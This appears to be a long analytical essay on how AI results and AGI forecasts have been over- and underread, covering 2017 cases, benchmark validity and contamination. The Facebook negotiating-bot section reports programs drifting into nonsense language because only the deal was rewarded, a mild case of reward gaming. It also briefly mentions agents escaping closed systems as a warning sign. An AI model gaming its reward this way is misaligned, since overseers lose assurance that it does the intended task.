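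Her ten years end in October 2027. As of spring 2026, most experts did not think AGI existed, so she may well be right about the date. Her reasons have held up less well. By the end of 2017 researchers had already published the Transformer, learning from unlabelled text, and reinforcement learning from human preferences, and developers built today's general models largely from these parts. Her first observation was correct, but it ended up supporting the other side, because companies were willing to buy thousands of times more computing power. Later researchers added important ideas, such as training models to reason at length, though it is debatable whether these count as new concepts.

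Another commenter asked what she meant by "confident". Someone who spreads their probability almost evenly over the coming century gives AGI a slightly less than 10 percent chance of arriving in the first ten years. That person could also call the claim false and still have good reason to prepare.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts differ as widely as those of 2017. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring results of the largest recent exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a much earlier date, but for a narrower milestone. The project is a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. The full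 forecast in the State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review published on 8 October, is "AGI 2027."

| Who | What must happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
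| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
| State of AI Report | "AGI", without a definition | 2027 |

LEAP's experts give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Their quartiles, on the same assumption, are 2039 and 2065. Once the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century is included, the year by which it is more likely than not falls somewhere in the late 2050s. That is close to the 2061 given by Grace's respondents, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and its survey came after ten more years of rapid progress. The surveys asked different people, and LEAP also requires most of the panel to agree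 that AGI has arrived, which might make its date later.

The panel may be too cautious about the near future. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a new record of 3.1 hours.

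Kokotajlo's group also checked its own record, and reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in AI 2027. That is still much faster than most people expected. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for delays from regulation or a deliberate slowdown.

"AGI 2027" will be hard for the State of AI Report to grade because the report hasn't stated what would count. Its overall record is respectable for a list of bold predictions. By its own count, 33 of its 69 forecasts since 2018 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

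Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A company could stop needing human programmers in 2028 while AI still did worse than good lawyers, teachers and managers at parts of their jobs. Kokotajlo could then be right about programming and the LEAP experts right about AGI.

The choice of forecasters still matters as much as it did for Walsh. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people, most of whom joined through posts on X and an AI newsletter. They expected HLMI very soon, using the same definition as Grace. People who follow AI closely enough to enter such a contest may know more than others, but they may also follow it because they already believe AGI is near.

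Real disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Much depends on what happens after AI automates programming. The other abilities might follow within a year or two if this automation greatly speeds up AI research, but they could take decades if research also depends on slow experiments, scarce chips and data that nobody has collected.

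The wording of the question also still affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years.

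## What the cases share and where they differ

The AGI forecasts of 2017 depended partly on how people interpreted the year's results. Some readers inferred too much about general intelligence in four of the five cases, and most inferred too little in the fifth.

| Case | What the researchers measured | What readers inferred | What the inference left out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathNet | How well a network learned a second task after a first | DeepMind had a plan for AGI, perhaps by the late 2020s | Nobody had tried a third task, and two pairs of games produced much of the gain | Modular networks got better at image tasks, while general models took another route |
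| Relation Networks | Accuracy on computer-generated questions about simple objects | Machines could reason about relations better than people | All the questions came from one generator | Such networks often failed on new shapes and rules, but comparing every pair proved useful |
| Dota 2 bot | Wins in one-on-one games with one hero | AI had mastered a game harder than Go | The duel had no teamwork and little long-term planning | A larger system beat the world champions in 2019 with a limited choice of heroes |
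| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Wins against other programs at three board games | AI no longer needed human knowledge, and one laboratory might race ahead | The programs had exact rules, a free simulator and a clear winner | Outsiders rebuilt the method, and others found ways to beat such programs |
| Transformer and sentiment neuron | Translation quality, and sentiment detection by a network trained to predict text | Translation and text analysis would improve | Researchers could combine the two ideas and train on more varied text | GPT and the general language models |

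### Why readers inferred too much

Critics of AI had described most of these mistakes long before 2017. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" before showing that it understood anything. He advised researchers to name the loop something like G0034, and then try to convince people that G0034 carries out part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename "state of mind" to G1073, the statement becomes "happiness is a G1073", and the program no longer seems to know much about happiness.

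*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) points out that benchmarks have wishful names too. Programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a headline announced that Microsoft's model had beaten humans at understanding language, though the test covered only a small part of that ability. The phrase "relational reasoning" likewise made the Relation Network's score sound like evidence of a broader ability than the one tested.

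McDermott's test shows how much of our admiration for a method comes from its name, but it can't be used to predict whether the method will matter. For example, "attention" is a flattering name for a weighted average, but under a duller name the Transformer would have seemed less interesting than it was.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) described a different mistake in an essay on bad AI predictions. He argued that people hear that a machine has performed a task and credit it with the general competence of a person who can do the same. Judging people this way works fairly well, because their abilities tend to go together. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gave the example of a program that correctly labeled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. Anyone who can do that can also point to the baby, but the program could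 locate the baby only roughly and might have mistaken a collage of baby parts for a baby. Greg Brockman's comparison of the Dota bot with a surgeon encouraged the same inference.

PathNet's abstract calls the system "a first step", a phrase the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long distrusted. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the idea of a "first step fallacy" to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Calling something a first step assumes that a last step exists and that nothing serious blocks the way to it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

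The argument shows that early success doesn't guarantee later success. Dreyfus concluded from it that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. That doesn't follow, since some first steps do lead to the goal. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy include a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", but that description now looks about right. Griffin had no comparable reason to think that a network that learned pairs of Atari games would keep improving until it became general. OpenAI did have some evidence of this kind for Dota, because its bot's rating had risen steadily with more training.

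Readers also see far more successes than failures. In July 2017 a MetaFilter member called Pyry complained that popular media make deep learning look like "a never-ending parade of surprises and successes", and said that networks do stupid things all the time, even for experienced researchers. The comment appeared in *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017), a thread about chatbots at Facebook. The same selection can happen within a paper. PathNet's Atari scores, for example, came from the best of many runs.

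Finally, laboratories and journalists both benefit when a result sounds more important. In Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared*, Brooks complained that companies exaggerate what their AI can do, which he called "AI washing". Even accurate information can exaggerate. DeepMind's chart of AlphaGo's power consumption, for example, was accurate but left out the power used in training. A laboratory can choose the name, the comparison and the best run, and a journalist can then pick the one sentence that mentions AGI.

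### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In the four cases above, people inferred too much from real events. In the summer of 2017, newspapers in several countries wrongly reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language.

The research was about bargaining. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, collected 5,808 typed negotiations between people hired on Mechanical Turk. Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Every player had private point values for the objects, which added up to 10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. A recurrent network first learned to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers tried two ways of making it bargain better:

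- **Practice for reward.** The program negotiated with another program, and training favoured whatever words had led to a good deal.
- **Looking ahead.** Before sending a message, the program generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and picked the candidate with the highest expected score.

The programs' English deteriorated during practice because the reward depended only on the deal, so nothing in it favoured normal sentences. When the researchers let both programs continue learning, they adapted to each other and drifted into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, later explained that a program might repeat a word five times to ask for five of something.

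Lewis and colleagues wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. They kept one of the two programs fixed as an imitator of humans. After every four updates that trained the other program for reward, they gave it one update on the human conversations. The paper mentions the drift in one sentence. Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal*, described the problem and the fix, so any reader could have learned in June that the researchers had already dealt with it.

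The announcement did also exaggerate the bots' abilities. It said that they could "think intelligently about what to say" and that the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". In the paper, 43 percent of the best bargainer's negotiations with people ended without a deal, compared with 24 percent for the simple imitator. People often took zero points rather than give in to a program that kept repeating its demand. The bargainer averaged 4.6 points and its human partners 4.2, while the imitator averaged 4.7 and its partners 5.8. The extra training therefore left the program's own score about the same and mainly reduced its partner's.

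Journalists were more interested in the drift, and their descriptions of what the researchers had done grew more dramatic over six weeks. The dates from July onwards come mostly from Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded*, a fact-check by the Indian site BOOM.

- **Mid-June:** The Atlantic noticed what it called "a buried line" in Facebook's report, as Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quotes it. The magazine's follow-up, which appears in Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), says the researchers had to "tweak their model".
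- **14 July:** The design site Co.Design published the strange conversation between two bots, "Bob" and "Alice". It correctly reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English, but its headline asked whether we should stop AI from inventing languages.
- **15 to 25 July:** Elon Musk told American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited.
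- **29 and 30 July:** The website Inquisitr combined the Co.Design conversation with Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and many Indian outlets copied IANS. Facebook had now "shut down" its AI.
- **1 August:** The Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph all ran alarming stories based on the June announcement, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017).

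Gizmodo's correction quoted another headline, in which Facebook's engineers panicked and pulled the plug. The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg made the story more attractive. In *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language*, Thubron suggested that the incident showed Musk might have a point. IANS even placed the incident a few days after the quarrel, although Facebook had described it a month earlier.

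On 31 July Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that researchers had for decades studied programs that invent languages, and that such programs often find unexpected ways to earn a reward. He wrote that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as "unplugging" an AI, because if it were, every researcher who has stopped a job on a computer would have shut down an AI. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." His team had stopped the runs that drifted and continued with a better method.

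The corrections were flawed too. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now has a note saying that nobody was afraid of the results, but it keeps its headline. The IANS report of Batra's complaint, in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), refers in its opening sentence to Facebook "shutting down one of its AI systems". Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* was more accurate, but its explanation that the AI was "too dumb" isn't quite right either, because the programs had learned to do what earned a reward and the researchers had forgotten to reward them for using English.

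Some readers recognized immediately that the story was wrong. Twenty-four minutes after the MetaFilter thread opened, Pyry guessed that the researchers had stopped the experiment because it had become uninteresting, "not because they were afraid of creating skynet". Pyry was right about the motive, two weeks before most of the false stories appeared. But Pyry's later guess about the cause was wrong, because it assumed that the programs had first learned to bargain in lists of numbers, when they had started from English conversations.

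The episode has become a standard example of how stories about AI exaggerate what the programs do. *If software is narrative*, a history of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, begins with it. The press also missed the more useful part of the research. Facebook's team had trained a language program with rewards while using human text to keep it from drifting away from human language, and developers of later chatbots had to prevent the same drift on a much larger scale.

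### Moving the bar

Underreading is harder to document because people usually just don't react. The Transformer and the sentiment neuron had few of the features that make people overread a result. Neither had beaten a famous person, and Google presented the Transformer as a better way to translate. Some readers also expected important results to need new methods, as Irpan did with Dota and a LessWrong commenter did with text prediction.

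Familiar methods can improve a great deal with better hardware and more data. Brooks recalled in 2015 that deep learning came thirty years after backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. In between, many researchers were sure that backpropagation had no future. Brooks added that they were wrong, but that it wouldn't have been surprising if they had been right.

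People also underread AI progress when they say they will take AI seriously once it can do a certain thing, then name something else when it does. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked this habit on 15 September 2026 in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalled that around 2006, he and other sceptics thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligent AI would take over without warning. They said there would be signs first, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped from the closed systems in which people ran them and worked together to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

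Aaronson argued that these things had now happened. A week earlier, news had broken of a solution to the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An OpenAI model produced the 166-page solution using at least $15 million of computing, building on an approach by two mathematicians. It showed that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, if a smooth outside force acts on it. Hardly any sceptic in 2006 would have asked for more than this, although people disputed how much credit the mathematicians and the AI each deserved, and the case without an outside force was still open in September.

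He complained about people who respond to each such event by claiming that nobody ever doubted it, when they had doubted it themselves, and then ask to be woken for the next one. As a test, he asked whether his younger self, if sent the news of the past few weeks twenty years ago, would have agreed that it looked like the start of a singularity. He answered yes, and concluded that people should accept their own earlier standard. He said he had been wrong too, and dated the "first rumblings" to AlphaGo, about a decade earlier.

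Brooks, who warned so well about overreading, also provides an example of the opposite mistake. In 2024 he wrote in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that language models "cannot reason at all", since they don't do what humans do when they reason. He may be right about the difference from humans, but he also claimed that calling what the models do "reasoning" leads to bad predictions of how well the technology will work. In mathematics, the people who thought language models couldn't reason were the ones badly surprised, first by DeepSeek's near-perfect Putnam score in 2025 and then by the proofs of 2026.

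### Were the old standards any good?

Sceptics can reply that many of these feats were poor definitions of AGI from the start, and that dropping a bad definition is a normal part of learning. They have good evidence. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers can fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests but struggle to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Playing chess feels harder to people than crossing a crowded room, so they misjudge which is harder for a machine. DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for AI.

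In 2015, Brooks made a related point about chess. Chess programs could beat anyone, but they couldn't explain in general terms why a move was good or teach a beginner. Someone who had expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent was therefore wrong about chess, and was right to stop using it as a test of general intelligence after seeing how the program worked.

This reply is strong against anyone who defines AGI by a single feat, but it doesn't fully answer Aaronson. His old list contained warning signs, and a sign doesn't have to define something to be good evidence of it, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Moravec's observation has also held up only in part. Mitchell's list of things that are easy for people and hard for machines includes walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation. Robots still struggle in unstructured places, but language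 models now converse fluently.

Aaronson's test has its own weakness. His younger self would have judged the news by the assumptions of 2006, including any mistaken ones about what else a machine that can solve a Millennium Problem must be able to do. Someone from 1957 might have been just as alarmed to hear that a computer would beat the world chess champion forty years later, even though that computer could only play chess. The news of 2026 is better evidence than the chess match because it covers several very different abilities. It still leaves a lot out, such as unloading a dishwasher, which Aaronson mentioned he has to do himself.

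Revising a standard honestly means admitting that one once held it and letting the result change some of one's other expectations. For example, a sceptic might conclude from the recent proofs that mathematics needs less general ability than they had thought, and also expect AI to take over other intellectual work sooner. Aaronson objects to people who change the standard but none of their forecasts.

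### Methods that spread and scores that depended on the test

The five cases differ most in how far their methods worked outside the original test. The Transformer spread the furthest, and readers had a hint of this in 2017, when it almost matched specialised parsers with little adjustment. Predicting text became just as important, but the evidence for it was weaker at the time.

AlphaZero's method spread to problems where a computer can easily generate practice and check the result. Observers could see both the spread and its limits by December 2017, because DeepMind had extended the method from Go to two other games and listed the knowledge it would need for each new problem. But nobody could see from the published matches that such programs had blind spots.

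With Dota, the audience could see the restrictions, but OpenAI had withheld the details of its method that would have suggested how much further the bot could go.

PathNet's scores depended heavily on the test conditions, and a careful reader could find most of the evidence of this in the paper. The Relation Network's CLEVR score also depended on the test, and a reader could have noticed that DeepMind gave no result for the version with swapped colours. The network's idea of comparing all pairs lasted longer than its score.

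In most of these cases, a reader in 2017 could find the main restrictions by reading the paper or knowing the game. It was much harder to predict how far a method would improve with more computing power, and the improvement surprised even OpenAI.

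## Tests of what a result shows

Most readers who misjudged the results of 2017 skipped a question they could have asked. Seven questions cover nearly everything that went wrong in the five cases. A reader can often answer the first few from the paper alone, but the last may take years to answer.

| Question | How to check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers measure, and against which people? | Read some test items and find out who the people were | A score on a narrow test takes the name of a broad ability |
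| What did the system receive? | List the rules, simulators, features, rewards and training data | Help from the designers, or a leaked answer, looks like learning |
| What does an ablation show? | Look for a version that lacks only the new part | The most interesting part gets the credit |
| How much of the gain came from computing power? | Compare methods with equal budgets | A bigger computer looks like a better idea |
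| Does the result survive small changes? | Change details that wouldn't bother a person | The system was using a shortcut |
| Does one trained system do several tasks? | Count the separately trained networks | Several narrow systems share one name |
| Have others reproduced it? | Look for independent reruns | The result came from luck, a bug or an undisclosed detail |

### What a test measures

A benchmark score measures how well a system did on certain test items. Before we treat it as a measure of "reading" or "reasoning", we need evidence that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it's named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. We can apply them to SQuAD, a popular reading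 test in 2017. Each SQuAD question is about one paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a phrase in that paragraph.

- **Face validity:** The test looks like a measure of the ability. SQuAD does, since it resembles a school reading exercise.
- **Content validity:** The items cover all the important parts of the ability. SQuAD does badly here, because no question requires a reader to combine several documents or to notice that the text contains no answer.
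- **Ecological and predictive validity:** The test resembles real use, and scores predict how a system will do there. A program with a high SQuAD score should also be good at finding the right clause in a contract.
- **Convergent and criterion validity:** Systems that do well on the test also do well on other tests of the same ability, or by a standard that people already trust.
- **Discriminant validity:** Scores agree less closely with tests of other abilities. If SQuAD ranked programs exactly as an arithmetic test did, both might be measuring something else, such as the size of the program.

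The choice of people to compare a system with matters for the same reason. "Superhuman" can mean better than a champion or better than three Mechanical Turk workers who rushed through the task, and people's scores can depend as much on practice as on ability.

Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32 percent included a human baseline. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so in most of the others a reader couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. In one of the review's examples, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic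 easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks of the same ability rank models similarly (convergent validity) and whether benchmarks of different abilities agree less (discriminant validity). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models.

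Reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly to one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

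The BBQ benchmark is labeled a test of social bias, but it seems to measure reasoning more than bias. One item says that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores also ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

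A correlation between scores on reasoning and knowledge tests doesn't prove that the tests measure the same ability. Children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age, and newer models are similarly better at most things. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single factor dominated the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, and that release date accounted for about half the variation in that factor. The benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a factor of their own. Yet several factors together predicted scores on those benchmarks slightly better than one did, so two standard ways of checking validity led to different conclusions. A record on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model has improved, but weaker evidence that it has improved at reasoning in particular.

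### What the system received

A system doesn't have to learn what its designers supply. AlphaGo Zero received the exact rules of Go, and the Dota bot received small rewards for useful actions. This is legitimate engineering, but anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere must supply something equivalent. If the developers don't say what they supplied, then by Irpan's rule for the Dota match, whatever they haven't shown remains unproven.

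ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from 2026, shows how much the setup can matter. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of coloured cells and the legal moves but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a program needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. A program scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more actions than people did.

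A language model plays a game through a harness, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that it scored 99.9 percent with another setup, called a Provider Adapter. Both figures are correct, and each measures the model together with its harness.

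Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 percent to 95 percent, with no change to its weights. Some of the gain may have come from reruns, because the group replayed any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better score.

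The worst way to help a model by accident is data contamination, in which test items or their solutions are in the training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. In 2017 researchers could usually prevent this by training on one part of a dataset and testing on another. Language models now train on much of the web, where people post benchmarks and discuss the solutions. Reusing old questions makes the problem worse, and 43 percent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed took items from earlier benchmarks.

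The best protection against contamination is a test that the model can't have seen, either because its makers keep it private or because they wrote it after training ended. Researchers can also write new questions in the style of an old test and compare the scores. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a study that did this for school mathematics and attributed part of the drop in scores to memorisation. A higher score on public questions than on private ones is also a warning sign, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent on the public ARC games and 8 percent on a set with restricted access. Contamination can't explain the open conjectures that AI proved in 2026, because there was no published proof to memorise.

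### Ablations and computing power

A new system usually differs from the old one in several ways, and an ablation can show which of them mattered. AlphaGo Zero's ablation pointed to the network design, while most readers focused on its training without human games. The comparison is fair only if researchers tune the version with a part removed as carefully as the full one. The systems compared with PathNet, for example, got far fewer training runs than PathNet did. An ablation also can't always show how much each part contributed. If two parts work only in combination, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so each seems to account for all of it.

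We need to check computing power separately because it improves so many methods. The best Atari scores of 2017 depended heavily on it. For today's models, we also have to count the computation they use to answer. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali mathematics problems with irrelevant details added, and reports that reasoning models did substantially better than ordinary ones but produced about five times as much text.

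Gains that come from computing power still matter, as OpenAI's later success at Dota showed. When a score rises steadily with computation, the reader should ask how much more computation anyone can afford, and when a gain comes from a new idea, where else that idea would work.

### Distracting sentences, July 2017

A program can do well on a test by using a shortcut, a pattern that happens to give the right answer most of the time. Researchers can expose the shortcut with a small change that breaks the pattern but wouldn't confuse a person. In the summer of 2017, two groups published experiments of this kind.

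Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that programs answered SQuAD questions by looking for a sentence with similar words. The best program scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2 on a scale called F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones. Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. It resembled the question but didn't answer it, and they produced it as follows:

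1. A program alters the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of roughly the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five people each correct the grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

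This left up to five versions of each sentence. In the harsher test, the researchers used whichever version led to the worst answer, and in the milder one they picked a version at random. They ran both on 1,000 questions.

| | Original paragraph | Random version added | Worst version added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen programs, average F1 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, F1 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

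The milder test is fairer to people, because the harsher one gave them up to five chances to make a careless mistake. People lost 3 points on the milder test, while the programs lost 29. When the four programs that Jia and Liang studied most closely gave a wrong answer on the harsher test, they almost always took it from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by training one program on paragraphs with distracting sentences. Its score on the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Passing an altered test therefore shows very little if the program was trained on the same alteration.

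Newer programs soon did much better. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) reports that one of the best programs of 2017 scored 39 on the harsher test, while BERT, from 2018, scored 64 and XLNet, from 2019, scored 69. Both newer programs were based on the Transformer and had first learned from large amounts of unlabelled text. These two ideas, which people interested in AGI had mostly overlooked in 2017, cut the errors by about half within two years.

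### Altered versions of Breakout, June 2017

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compares two programs on altered versions of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One program uses A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns which move to make in each situation. The other, the group's own Schema Network, learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick. It then works backwards from a reward to the moves that would lead to it.

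Both programs trained on an ordinary version of Breakout and then played altered versions without further practice. One version of A3C received only the screen image, and another also received data about the objects in it. The table gives average points per game.

| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
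| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks, which moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game, so raising the paddle or adding a wall made little difference to its score. A3C did badly even with the raised paddle, a change that a person might not notice. But the group gave no standard-game score for A3C in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of its poor performance came from the changes and how much from poor learning. They also asserted, without testing anyone, that people have no trouble with such changes.

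Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested both people and programs on altered Atari games. They made about 30 changes to 17 games, and most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stops all the cars. In Pong, another keeps the opponent still while the ball approaches the player, which makes programs play worse if they have learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. All the programs did significantly worse over the full set of changes, whereas the 128 people, who each tried one game and one altered version of it, generally adapted well. The title is too sweeping, though, because one program, IMPALA, still beat the expert human scores on average after the changes.

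### Newer models on altered tests

Today's general models have more varied weaknesses. Golsefid altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways and gave the resulting 4,473 items to four models, none among the strongest by the time the results appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98 percent of the original problems right. With irrelevant sentences added, it scored 97 on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with and without the added sentences, but the older GPT-4o mini fell from 89 to 68. In *DAGGER*, small reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points on the Bengali problems.

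Golsefid's models did worst when a problem had an impossible premise. Three of them pointed this out only 7 or 8 percent of the time, and the usual mistake was to calculate an answer anyway. The instructions asked for a number, which may have encouraged this, but the same models noticed missing information more than 90 percent of the time.

Chatbots with similar scores on a normal test can score very differently on an altered one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that four chatbots each correctly answered between 88 and 96 percent of ordinary news questions. When the questions contained a subtle error, such as the wrong person or date, Grok 4 got 70 percent right, but GPT-5 got 19 percent, barely more than it would get by guessing among the six options.

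ARC-AGI-3 tests more than Kansky's test did, because its games are unfamiliar and the player must work out the goal. The best verified score was 0.5 percent in March 2026, 8 percent in July and 63 percent in September. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 percent with a Provider Adapter. A3C's trouble with a raised paddle is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now.

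### One trained system or one recipe

If a single trained system does many tasks, we have evidence that the system is general. If researchers retrain the same design for each task, we have evidence that the design is useful, but each resulting system may be narrow. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure "intelligence" and measure generality instead:

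generality of M = average of f(t) over the tasks t

Here f(t) is how well the system M does on task t, from 0 to 1. Suppose the tasks are chess, shogi and Go, and a system scores 1 for superhuman play and 0 if it can't play. Each AlphaZero network plays only one of these games, so its generality is one third. We can credit "AlphaZero" with all three games only if we mean the training method, which DeepMind's researchers had to apply three times.

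Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on easy ones, so they would also look at how success changes with difficulty. The choice of tasks matters too, since a language model looks very general if all the tasks involve text and much less so if half of them involve housework.

### Reproducing numbers and conclusions

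Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes reproducing a result from reproducing the conclusion people draw from it. Other researchers reproduce a result by rebuilding the system and getting similar numbers, but to test the conclusion they vary the experiment and see whether the broader claim still holds. AlphaZero's result held up well, since outsiders built strong Go programs with its method. The conclusion that such programs were simply better than people at Go held up less well, because some of them lost to opponents that human amateurs could beat. A machine-checked proof is unusually easy to confirm, since anyone with the file can run the checker again.

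People should try to reproduce reported failures too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4, at a low effort setting, solved only 7 of 11 problems about rules with chains of exceptions. There turned out to be no script that reproduced this figure, and the model solved all 11 problems when they were run again, so the paper withdrew the claim. It gives a fault in the testing software as the most likely cause.

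### When a good method fails the tests

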